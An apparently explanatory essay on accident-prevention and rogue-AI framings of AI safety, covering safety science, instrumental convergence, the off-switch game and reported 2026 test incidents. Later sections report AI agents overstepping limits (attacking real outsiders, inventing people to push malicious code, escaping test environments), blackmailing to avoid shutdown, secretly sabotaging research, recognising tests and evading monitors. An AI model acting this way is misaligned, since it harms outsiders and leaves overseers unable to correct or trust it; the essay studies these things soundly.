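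Engineers often get around this by calculating the chance of a disaster from the chance that each safeguard fails. If two independent checks on updates each miss a fatal bug in 1 year out of 100, both will miss one in 1 year out of 10,000. But if both checks use the same simulated house, a bug that gets past one will probably get past the other, and the true figure could be close to 1 in 100. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn that organisations often multiply small probabilities in this way and then ignore the risk. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. A second seal had reassured officials, but the first seal's failure caused the second to fail too, according to Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*.

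For general-purpose AI, engineers cannot even list every disaster that belongs in the table. Habli considers this analysis difficult but feasible for a system with one job, such as reading traffic signs. It is much harder for a model whose developers deliberately did not specify its purpose.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, and the instruments gave partly contradictory readings, so the operators acted on a wrong picture of the reactor. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems with two features. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. The other is tight coupling, where one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.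 Extra safeguards may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest.

AI systems can have both features. In a hospital, for example, one AI agent might order drugs, another schedule operations and a third check their work, all within seconds and all running on the same model. An error could spread before any human noticed it, and the checker might make the same error. Ordinary software already fails in this way. Kroll and colleagues mention a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software that crashed millions of computers in 2024 and disrupted transport and finance. According to Perrow's theory, the best protection is sometimes to keep systems slow and separate, or not to build them.

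Perrow's theory is easy to apply too loosely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who uses it has to show which interactions would cause trouble in a particular deployment. Leveson and colleagues also find that the theory predicts accidents poorly. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He rated mining as much simpler, yet it has killed many people. They think Perrow was wrong to classify whole industries, because engineers can choose how tightly to couple a design. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart.

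### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers responded to Perrow by studying organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents, including aircraft carriers and nuclear plants. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises their findings and applies them to AI. These organisations study near misses and look for several explanations for any strange event. They treat a long period without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. Some staff always know what the system is doing, teams practise responding to surprises, and anyone can halt operations.

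Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot work like this. Police in South Wales tried face recognition at 15 public events, where it correctly flagged 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms. A police force could cope with that by having officers check every alarm, but an officer with a body camera who is facing an armed suspect could not do those checks. Dietterich also wants AI systems to watch their human colleagues for overconfidence and to have the power to halt operations, which might worry people who fear rogue AI.

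*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends the same approach to the companies that build advanced AI, but they would find it hard to follow. Leveson and colleagues object that the original researchers picked organisations with good safety records, which does not show that the organisations' habits caused those records. Those organisations also understood their technology almost completely and changed it slowly. In peacetime, aircraft carrier crews could cancel flights in bad weather with little loss. AI companies compete to release new models every few months and only partly understand how the models work.

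Commercial pressure can also make a careful organisation less careful over time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "normalization of deviance" in her study of the Challenger disaster. NASA's engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but each safe landing made the damage look more acceptable. Eventually the people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was dangerous. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same pressures exist in AI companies, which set their own safety standards and may treat each uneventful release as evidence that the next will be safe.

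They admit that they cannot prove AI companies are drifting, because a company that loosens its safety policy may instead have learned that a rule was useless. They propose checking whether such changes tend to follow new safety findings or competitors' releases. Until someone does this, their argument shows that AI companies work under the conditions that preceded earlier disasters, but not how often those conditions lead to one.

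### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both schools confuse safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed although none of its parts had failed. Its legs produced a brief signal when they unfolded, as engineers expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

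Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts start with a constraint, such as "the engines must not stop before landing", and ask who or what enforces it at each level, from the software through the managers to the regulator. Each controller relies on a model of the system below it and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. Accidents happen when the controls are too weak or a controller's model is wrong.

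In the case of the scalded child, the constraint is that bathwater must stay below a certain temperature. The robot misjudged the temperature because limescale had affected its sensor. The maker had removed the second check, perhaps because its engineers believed that sensors rarely fail, and it may never have heard that owners were silencing the warnings. An analyst would recommend changes at each of these levels without having to choose a main culprit.

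The method also applies to deadlines. When Leveson's group modelled NASA's plans to return to the Moon, they found that rushing development would shorten the schedule by less than 2 percent, because engineers would have to redo so much work. It would also make the design much less safe. The result comes from a simulation of one programme, but it is relevant to the common assumption that AI companies save a lot of time by cutting corners.

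*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) uses Leveson's approach to criticise the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by 96 experts. Dobbe says the report concentrates on technical fixes and that people in the field mistake a reliable model for a safe system. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction, because safety depends on how and where a system is used. That goes too far, because a model can get worse while its users stay the same, as GPT-4o did when an update made it flatter them, and it is useful to have a word for that.

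### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The accident meaning of "AI safety" first became common among computer scientists after Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The team worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and Dario Amodei and Chris Olah later helped to found Anthropic. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may result from poor design. It argues that researchers could make more progress on problems ready for experiments than on scenarios about superintelligent machines, which often led to imprecise speculation. It does not deny that such machines might be dangerous.

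Their main example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices. It illustrates five problems.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Where the design went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Negative side effects** | Knock over a vase to clean faster | The goal covers cleaning and ignores everything else |
| **Reward hacking** | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess | The reward depends on what the robot sees |
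| **Scalable oversight** | Throw away somebody's phone | It cannot ask people about every object |
| **Safe exploration** | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | It learns by trying things out |
| **Distributional shift** | Use its office habits in a factory, where they are dangerous | Its training did not resemble its workplace |

The obvious solutions often fail. To prevent side effects, the designers could penalise the robot for any change to the room, but it would then have a reason to stop people from moving the furniture. They could instead penalise it only for differences from how the room would have looked had it done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. They could also penalise the robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. One standard measure of influence depends on how many outcomes an agent can reliably choose between.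 By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes gives the robot very little influence, because it has only two settings.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared three of the five problems with real failures and found that the list left out most of what had gone wrong. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The crash looks like unsafe exploration, since the company was using public roads to improve its software, but human supervision also failed. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the person in the driver's seat had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check for this but rarely did, and the board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". Prosecutors charged the driver, whom Kroll and colleagues describe as a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a whole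 system.

Two years earlier, a Tesla on Autopilot had hit a truck in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Researchers worry about whether people will be able to interrupt an AI system, and this driver could have taken over at any moment but had come to rely on Autopilot too much. Raji and Dobbe's third case is a system for advising on cancer treatment, based on IBM's Watson, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million. Privacy law prevented the system from learning from patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journals, and doctors never trusted it enough to use it on patients. IBM had more success with genetic data, which suited the technology better, so the best answer to an oversight problem is sometimes to use AI for a different task.

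Amodei and colleagues could reply that they were writing for machine-learning researchers, who cannot change how Uber is run. The critics also chose their three cases, so these cannot show how often organisations are at fault, and the NTSB looks for organisational causes as part of its job. The criticism is still a good one, because the interrupt function in the Tesla worked and a researcher who tested only the machine would have passed it.

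### Accidents, misuse and structure

Writers on AI policy often divide the risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which a person uses it to do wrong. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this division leaves out structural risks, which come from the incentives and circumstances that a technology creates.

Their example is the railways of 1914. Some historians think that interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and that this helped start the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect if it helped countries find each other's nuclear submarines. A government that feared losing its weapons might strike first, even if every AI system worked perfectly.

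Structure also affects accidents. Uber's car had detected the woman in Tempe early enough to stop, but engineers had disabled its automatic emergency braking because they feared that sudden stops would make the car look worse than its rivals. Uber's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the project. More careful engineers might have left the braking enabled, but others under the same pressure could easily have made the same choice.

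That decision does not fit neatly into any of the categories. The engineers did not want to hurt anyone, but they turned off a safeguard on purpose. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger objects to dividing risks into accidents and misuse because he thinks a catastrophe caused by negligence would be neither. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that calling something an accident does not excuse anyone. People call the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah thinks "structural" is more likely to suggest that no one in particular did wrong.

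This is partly a disagreement about the connotations of the word "accident". It is more useful to ask how much malice, carelessness and pressure each contributed to an event than to put the event in one category. In Tempe there was a lot of carelessness and pressure, and no sign of malice.

### Speaking of "AI accidents"

Around 2017, some people in the effective altruism movement, where many worry about extinction, discussed whether to say "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk". Supporters thought "AI risk" made people picture superintelligent machines, so sceptics said they did not believe in it, even though they worried about self-driving cars and biased algorithms as much as anyone. The word "accident" also makes clear that the danger does not require an evil machine.

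Supporters of this framing placed AI accidents on a single scale, with a car crash near the bottom, then a household robot that cooks the cat because its owner asked for dinner, and a superintelligent system with a badly chosen goal at the top. People could support the same research even if they disagreed about which accidents were worth worrying about. An official who was afraid of sounding ridiculous could raise the subject of accidents in general, and that would include the worst ones.

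Other members of the movement were unconvinced. One thought the phrase suggested robots bumping into things, and that most robotics researchers could then claim money meant for preventing catastrophe, as chemists had done by relabelling their work as nanotechnology. Another suspected a bait and switch, in which people who agreed to prevent accidents would find they had endorsed a theory about superintelligence. The most substantial objection was that an accident is a departure from normal operation, whereas the fear about advanced AI is that a system might do enormous harm while working normally toward the goal its designers gave it.

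That objection is weaker against the word's meaning in safety science than against its everyday meaning, since the Mars Polar Lander also crashed while working as specified. But the proposal was about how the public would understand the word. One participant suggested testing it on AI researchers, which would have been a better way to settle the matter than arguing. The phrase did reach policy writing. Arnold and Toner (2021) used it in *AI Accidents*, a brief from the think tank CSET, to warn officials about fragile AI in cars, hospitals, power plants and weapons.

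### Safety cases, incident reports and investigators

People who think of AI safety as accident prevention usually want institutions like those in aviation and nuclear power. As of late 2026, some such institutions exist for AI, though mostly in partial form.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began to require them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. AI companies have adopted the term, but Khlaaf and Myers West say the companies have made it meaningless. For example, a company might argue that its model will not undermine safety measures without saying what counts as undermining, how likely it is or what the model is for. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the original meaning, since companies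 that sign it promise to explain to regulators why they consider a model's risks acceptable.

A safety case also needs a critic whose doubts are sincere. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a person assigned to play devil's advocate had little effect because the others knew the dissent was only a role.

Incident databases collect failures so that others can learn from them. The AI Incident Database and a similar service from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rely heavily on news reports, so they leave out most near misses. Aviation has a better source in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes. NASA runs the system separately from the regulator and removes names from the reports. Barkett and colleagues want a similar system for AI.

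Some reporting is now compulsory. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but a similar duty for high-risk systems depends on rules the EU has postponed. Since January 2026 California has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, so a reporting system modelled on accidents already covers behaviour that most people would call rogue.

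The largest gap is the lack of independent investigators. The NTSB can examine a self-driving car crash and publish findings that embarrass both the manufacturer and the regulator. The United States has no such board for chatbots or AI agents. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI published a report on its own agents. Barkett and colleagues propose an AI version of the NTSB whose funding and access would not depend on AI companies.

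### Machines that plan

Accident theories developed around machines that do not plan. A valve that sticks open cannot search for a way past the backup valve, but an AI agent can search for a way past its safeguards. If three independent barriers each stop 99 percent of random faults, only one fault in a million will get through all three. But an agent that tries thousands of ways to finish a task does not test the barriers at random. If there is a way through, the agent may well find it, so the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies. The agents that reached Hugging Face got out of their test environment by combining several security flaws.

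*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents from misalignment, in which AI systems "knowingly act against developer intent". The line is less clear in practice. Amodei and colleagues counted a cleaning robot switching off its own camera as an accident, even though the robot had defeated a safeguard.

Safety scientists can fairly answer that they have always dealt with people who plan around safeguards. Parents silence alarms, and Uber's engineers turned off a brake. Leveson and colleagues consider backup systems one of the weakest forms of protection and prefer to remove the hazard. A water heater that cannot heat water above 45 degrees protects a child equally from a robot with a broken sensor and from one trying to meet a deadline. But designers can remove a hazard only if they know about it in advance, which is easier for a bath than for an agent with internet access.

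Kroll and colleagues go further and reject questions about risk "from AI" altogether, because they think harm comes from how the parts of a real system interact. That approach leads to good questions about the Hugging Face intrusion, such as why the test environment had a way out and who was watching. But the agents also searched for a way out, and an investigator who ignored that would miss why several separate flaws became one route. Khlaaf and Myers West called worries about such behavior speculative in 2025. Their complaint that companies define the danger too vaguely is still sound, but the intrusion makes the danger harder to dismiss.

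Computer security offers a partial solution, because its practitioners already assume an intelligent opponent who will find any gap. Habli distinguishes accidents from security events by whether someone acted maliciously, and a skilled agent without malice falls between the two. Preventing accidents with AI agents probably requires security methods even when no one intends harm.

The objection is weaker against Leveson's theory than against multiplying probabilities, but her theory depends on feedback. Managers and regulators can control a system only if they have an accurate picture of it, and a capable agent might give them a false one. Accident prevention also depends on being able to study what went wrong. After Challenger broke up, investigators worked out why and recommended changes before the shuttle flew again. Barkett and colleagues warn that people might be unable to recover from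 a large enough AI failure, or to understand it well enough to learn from it.

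## AI safety as protection against rogue machines

Accident theories don't easily account for machines that plan, such as the agents that reached Hugging Face, but fiction writers have imagined such machines for two centuries. As a result, many people think of a film when they hear "AI safety". The researchers who worry about rogue AI rely on an argument that partly resembles those stories but doesn't depend on their most famous parts.

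### From Frankenstein to Skynet

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student named Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life and runs away from it in disgust. The creature learns to speak by spying on a family, but they drive it out when they see it, and it starts killing the people Victor loves. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," it tells him. The creature is dangerous because people wronged it, and many later stories copied this resentment. Victor also begins to build it a female companion but tears her apart, partly because he fears the pair's descendants could threaten humanity.

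Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. In the play, a factory sells artificial workers all over the world. A scientist there makes some of them more like humans, and they lead a revolt that kills everyone except one builder, whom the robots spare because he works with his hands. One of the factory's directors says the company could not have stopped making robots, because the whole world wanted them.

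Isaac Asimov was tired of this plot and called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex". From the early 1940s he wrote about robots whose built-in laws require them, in order of priority, to keep people from harm, obey orders and protect themselves. In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium, and it circles the selenium pool for hours. Danger near the pool holds it back, because the men gave the order too casually for it to have much force and the manufacturer had strengthened self-protection in this expensive model. Asimov's robots mostly cause trouble by following badly designed rules.

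HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills four of its five crew members after learning that the two who are awake may disconnect it. "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it," it calmly tells the survivor. *The Terminator* (1984) has a more obvious enemy in Skynet, a computer network that runs American defences. Skynet decides that all people are a threat, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robots that look like metal skeletons. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet had become self-aware and attacked when its operators tried to shut it down.

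In the standard plot that came out of these works, a machine becomes conscious, resents its makers, openly rebels and turns into an enemy people can see and shoot at. HAL and Asimov's robots fit this plot badly and are closer to what researchers worry about.

### "Rogue" as a technical term

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". The definition depends on what the system could do and leaves out consciousness, feelings and motives.

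Bengio's definition of a rogue AI also doesn't require the system to disobey anyone. In the simplest case he describes, a person deliberately builds such a system to kill people. Most writers on AI policy would call this misuse, because the system would be doing what its owner wanted. The harder case, which is what most researchers mean by "rogue", is a system that does great harm although nobody wanted it to.

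Organisations that test for such behaviour use drier language and include much smaller events. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, writes about "unsanctioned" actions. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given". Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has analysed the risk that a model working inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make serious harm more likely later. A model could do this by altering the results of safety research.

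### The argument for loss of control

Researchers have put the argument in several ways, but most versions make four claims.

1. People give AI systems goals.
2. Those goals can be wrong, so that a system pursuing them would hurt people.
3. For most goals, a system does better if it keeps its resources and stays switched on.
4. A capable enough system could succeed in this even if people tried to stop it.

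If all four are true, people could permanently lose control of an AI system. Bengio argues only that people could build such a system once they know how to build machines smarter than themselves, not that anyone will.

The claim that people give AI systems goals is the easiest to accept. According to a summary of Bengio's view in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, people use toasters and calculators to accomplish their own goals, but they often give an AI system a goal and leave it to find the solution. The best objection is that nobody has to do this, and Bengio agrees. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and could check the actions of AI agents. But customers pay for agents that get things done, and a company that refuses to build them will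 probably lose business to one that does.

### Wishes that come true

The worry that a machine might be given the wrong goal goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that a machine might act too fast for people to interrupt it, so they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

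Wiener took his warnings from stories about wishes granted too literally, which are older than stories about robot revolts. He used W. W. Jacobs's tale "The Monkey's Paw" more than once. In it, a couple wish on a magic paw for £200. The next day, a machine kills their son at work, and they receive £200 in compensation. The paw grants what they asked for, without malice. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point in *Human Compatible* (2019) with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

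Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so even a very intelligent machine might keep a foolish goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to an end. A very intelligent machine told to make paper clips might understand that people did not want the whole planet turned into paper clips, but do it anyway.

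Bengio also draws a comparison with companies. Society wants companies to provide useful goods and services without doing harm, but that is hard to write into an instruction, so it asks them to make a profit within the law. Some then pollute because paying the fine is cheaper than avoiding it, and some lobby to change the law. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, makes a similar comparison but is more hopeful, because people have been correcting one another's incentives with laws for thousands of years. Both are right about companies, but it is unclear whether people would have time to amend the rules for a machine that acts faster than a legislature.

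A newer objection is that the stories about wishes are out of date. Wiener was thinking of machines that could only take an instruction literally. A modern language model was trained on millions of pages about what people want, and if asked to fix the climate, it can explain why killing everyone would be a bad solution. This makes the crudest mistakes less likely. But a model that can describe what people want may still do something else, and in 2026 researchers measured the gap between what models can describe and what they do.

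### Coffee and the off switch

The least obvious claim in the argument is that an AI would seek resources and resist being shut down. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, explained it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) using a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers take special care, he argued, the robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, because it can't win games while it is off. It will also try to get more computers, because they would help it play better. Bostrom extended this into a general theory, and Russell gave a simpler example: a robot told to fetch the coffee can't do so if it has been switched off. On this view, Asimov's robots did not need a law of self-protection, because any robot with a task would already have a reason to protect itself.

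A simple example shows why the claim covers "most" goals and not all. Suppose a machine can end up in ten different situations, one of which is being off. If its goal ranks the ten in random order, being off comes first one time in ten, and in the other nine cases the machine does better by staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). But developers do not choose goals at random. They train models on human approval and withdraw some that behave badly, so the share of possible goals that favor staying on is weak evidence of the goals that real systems end up with.

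LeCun's best-known objection is that machines have no drive to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people want power because they descend from social animals that competed for it. Intelligence is separate from that drive, and nobody needs to build the drive into a machine. This is a good reply to *The Terminator*, but it works less well against Omohundro and Russell, whose hypothetical robots have no drive to dominate and resist shutdown only because it would stop them from playing chess or fetching coffee.

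Bengio agrees that designers should never give AI systems a survival instinct, but he is less sure that leaving it out is enough to prevent it. Companies and armies compete, and they copy whichever systems do best. This is also a kind of selection, which could favour systems that act more independently, even if no designer asked for self-preservation.

LeCun made a better objection in an online debate with Russell and Bengio in 2019. He argued that the robot has no reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Limited tasks do seem safer, but a robot could do a good deal of damage before it delivers the coffee. The designer also still has to know which safeguards to specify, the problem Wiener raised.

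Russell and three colleagues, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found a possible solution in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). They gave the robot a reason to leave its off switch alone by making it unsure what its owner wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot is considering an action with a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth minus 10 points. The owner knows which value is correct.

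| What the robot does | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Acts at once and disables the switch | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Proposes the action and lets the owner decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The robot does best by letting the owner decide, because the owner will stop it only when the action is bad. If U is the value of the action to the owner, the general rule is

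E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the expected value. The left side is the value of leaving the decision to an owner who knows U, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone.

This result depends on the robot being unsure whether its action is good and on the owner judging that well. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, and the owner wrongly stops one good action in ten, leaving the off switch alone is worth 9 on average and disabling it is worth 10. Developers also do not know how to train a large language model to reason this way reliably. The result is still useful because it shows that a supposed law about machines is a design problem, with a known solution in at least one simple case.

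### Could it succeed?

A chess robot that resists shutdown is merely a nuisance as long as its owner can unplug it. Bengio gives several reasons why a more capable system might be harder to stop. Even without a body, it could copy itself to other computers, and the copies could pool what they learned. It could also quickly read more than any person could in a lifetime, find weaknesses in computer security and persuade people to help it.

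Narayanan and Kapoor, who also argue that safety is not a property of a model, dispute this part most directly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what a system can do from the power it has over the world, which depends largely on what people allow it to do. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly and usually try it first on jobs where mistakes do little harm. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail at those jobs and never get control of a power station. Meanwhile, people can audit it, monitor it, restrict its access and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other dangerous technology, and none of these precautions requires a perfect model.

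Bengio's argument also has a gap that helps their case. A rogue system more capable than people could still be stopped, because people would have other AI systems helping them, and those might outnumber it. He needs some reason to think attack would be easier than defence, or that many systems would fail in the same way at once. The second is quite plausible, since companies run enormous numbers of copies of the same model.

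The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that good behaviour in low-stakes jobs is weak evidence of safety if a system can tell when people are testing it. They also describe how careful organisations introduce technology, but AI companies are under pressure to be less careful. Their argument is strongest as a description of how people could keep control, but it may not predict what people will do.

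### Consciousness, malice and intent

With the argument laid out, it is possible to check it against the fiction.

| Element of the stories | Does the argument need it? |
|---|---|
| **Awakening** | No. The system has to plan, but there need not be anything it feels like to be that system |
| **Resentment** | No. The chess robot has nothing against anyone |
| **Rebellion** | Not in the open. The system may still be doing the job that people gave it |
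| **A visible enemy** | No. It could be software on rented computers that seems helpful |
| **Resistance to shutdown, as with HAL** | Usually, since people could otherwise correct the mistake |
| **A badly chosen rule, as in Asimov** | Yes, or a goal that goes wrong in training |

The argument does not require machines to be conscious or malicious, though critics often attack it by denying that they will be. A person can be certain that no computer will ever feel anything and still accept all four claims, just as people usually worry about losing to a chess program without asking whether it is conscious. Malice would make a system more dangerous, but the argument concerns systems without it. Bengio's example is a machine that kills people because they are in the way of fixing the climate.

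A subtler objection is that the word "rogue" implies a mind, because a rogue knows the rules and breaks them, while software only produces outputs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made an argument about chess computers in 1971 that answers this well. A player can best predict such a computer's moves by supposing that it wants to win and can see threats, even though the player knows it is a machine. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It is justified to the extent that its predictions are accurate, and it leaves open whether the computer has an inner life.

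The word "rogue" can still mislead, because it suggests that the AI broke its orders, which may not have happened. After AI agents attacked real people in a British test in July 2026, Semafor wrote that the agents "were doing what was asked of them", since the test was about attacking computers, but still found the episode alarming. Scientific American put "rogue" in quotation marks in the headline of Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (2026). "Unsanctioned" is duller but more accurate, because it means only that nobody had given permission, whatever the reason for the behavior.

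### Tests and incidents in 2026

Until recently, most evidence for the argument came from thought experiments and toy programs. The test Semafor described was a cybersecurity challenge in which an agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI ran it 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and invented people to press for the code's acceptance. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

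The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking, and had not told them to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). But under those conditions Mythos 5 acted this way repeatedly, in 9 of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports. It pursued a harmless goal with harmful methods, which is the kind of mistake Wiener worried about. The task was also limited, like fetching coffee, but that did not prevent the model from using such methods.

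At first AISI could not tell whether the model had understood that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out by replaying the episode in a simulation. They edited the notes the model was working from, adding up to 16 pieces of information that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. When the researchers asked it directly, the model increasingly agreed that an attack would harm a real person. When they let it continue the task, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

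This is the best evidence so far against the hope that a model which understands what people want will act accordingly. The researchers also collected 15 kinds of bad reasoning that led models to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as evidence, though many real programmers use them. All 15 kinds of mistake favoured continuing the task. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to finish the job, perhaps because training had rewarded finished jobs. They report nothing resembling Skynet's awakening or the creature's resentment. They admit that their evidence for training as the cause is indirect, since they do not know how the companies trained the models.

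They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, in 8 percent. Anthropic's newer models almost never did, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so they may have improved or may only have recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of its runs it correctly stated that its tools were returning fake results. All of these were hacking challenges, and the researchers do not know how far the findings apply to other work.

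Some smaller incidents occurred outside AISI's test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The company says the effects were minimal and considers this conduct much less serious than the hacking incidents. The cases suggest that overstepping to complete a task is not confined to one badly arranged experiment. However, Anthropic is reporting on its own product and leaves out many details.

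How often this happens depends on what one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four serious incidents in about 481 million transcripts of its models' work, or one in 120 million, but in most of those transcripts the model had little opportunity to attack anybody. Anthropic had earlier found three of the four in about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. In AISI's challenge the figure for Mythos 5 was about one in five. The low figures are relevant to how worried a customer should be today, while the high one is more relevant to the argument about loss of control, which concerns capable systems with hard tasks and plenty of access.

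Models also differ widely. In the 100 simulated challenges, Järviniemi and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7 percent of runs, far less often than Mythos 5. Nobody had asked for such attacks, so the results support the claim that a system can pursue its task in ways that would hurt people. They also lend some support to LeCun, because such large differences between models suggest that developers may be able to reduce this behavior. But GPT-5.5's written reasons for holding back were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack if doing so were easier. Attacking an outsider to finish a task is also very different from resisting shutdown.

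There is much less evidence that AI systems try to stay switched on. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from the year before in which models blackmailed a fictional user to avoid shutdown, and notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against this. In 11 of 20 runs of a newer simulation, a Google model secretly interfered with research it objected to, while ten other models never did so in 200 runs. The researchers adjusted their scenarios until they found failures, so they advise against treating these rates as typical. Their work shows that current models can resist in this way, but it does not show that most goals produce such resistance, which is what Omohundro's argument would predict. The models may have learned it from stories about machines that resist shutdown.

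None of this evidence shows that an AI system could defeat a determined effort to stop it. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of a competent institution. Developers also catch many problems before release. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, notes that nearly all the severe incidents with that earlier model involved versions that had not been released outside the company.

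But people can only contain what they notice. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026, but the company's first search missed it, and it was not found until August at the earliest. Järviniemi and colleagues add that one of Anthropic's automated monitors would probably have missed another of the four, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

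## What stories and wording do to public belief

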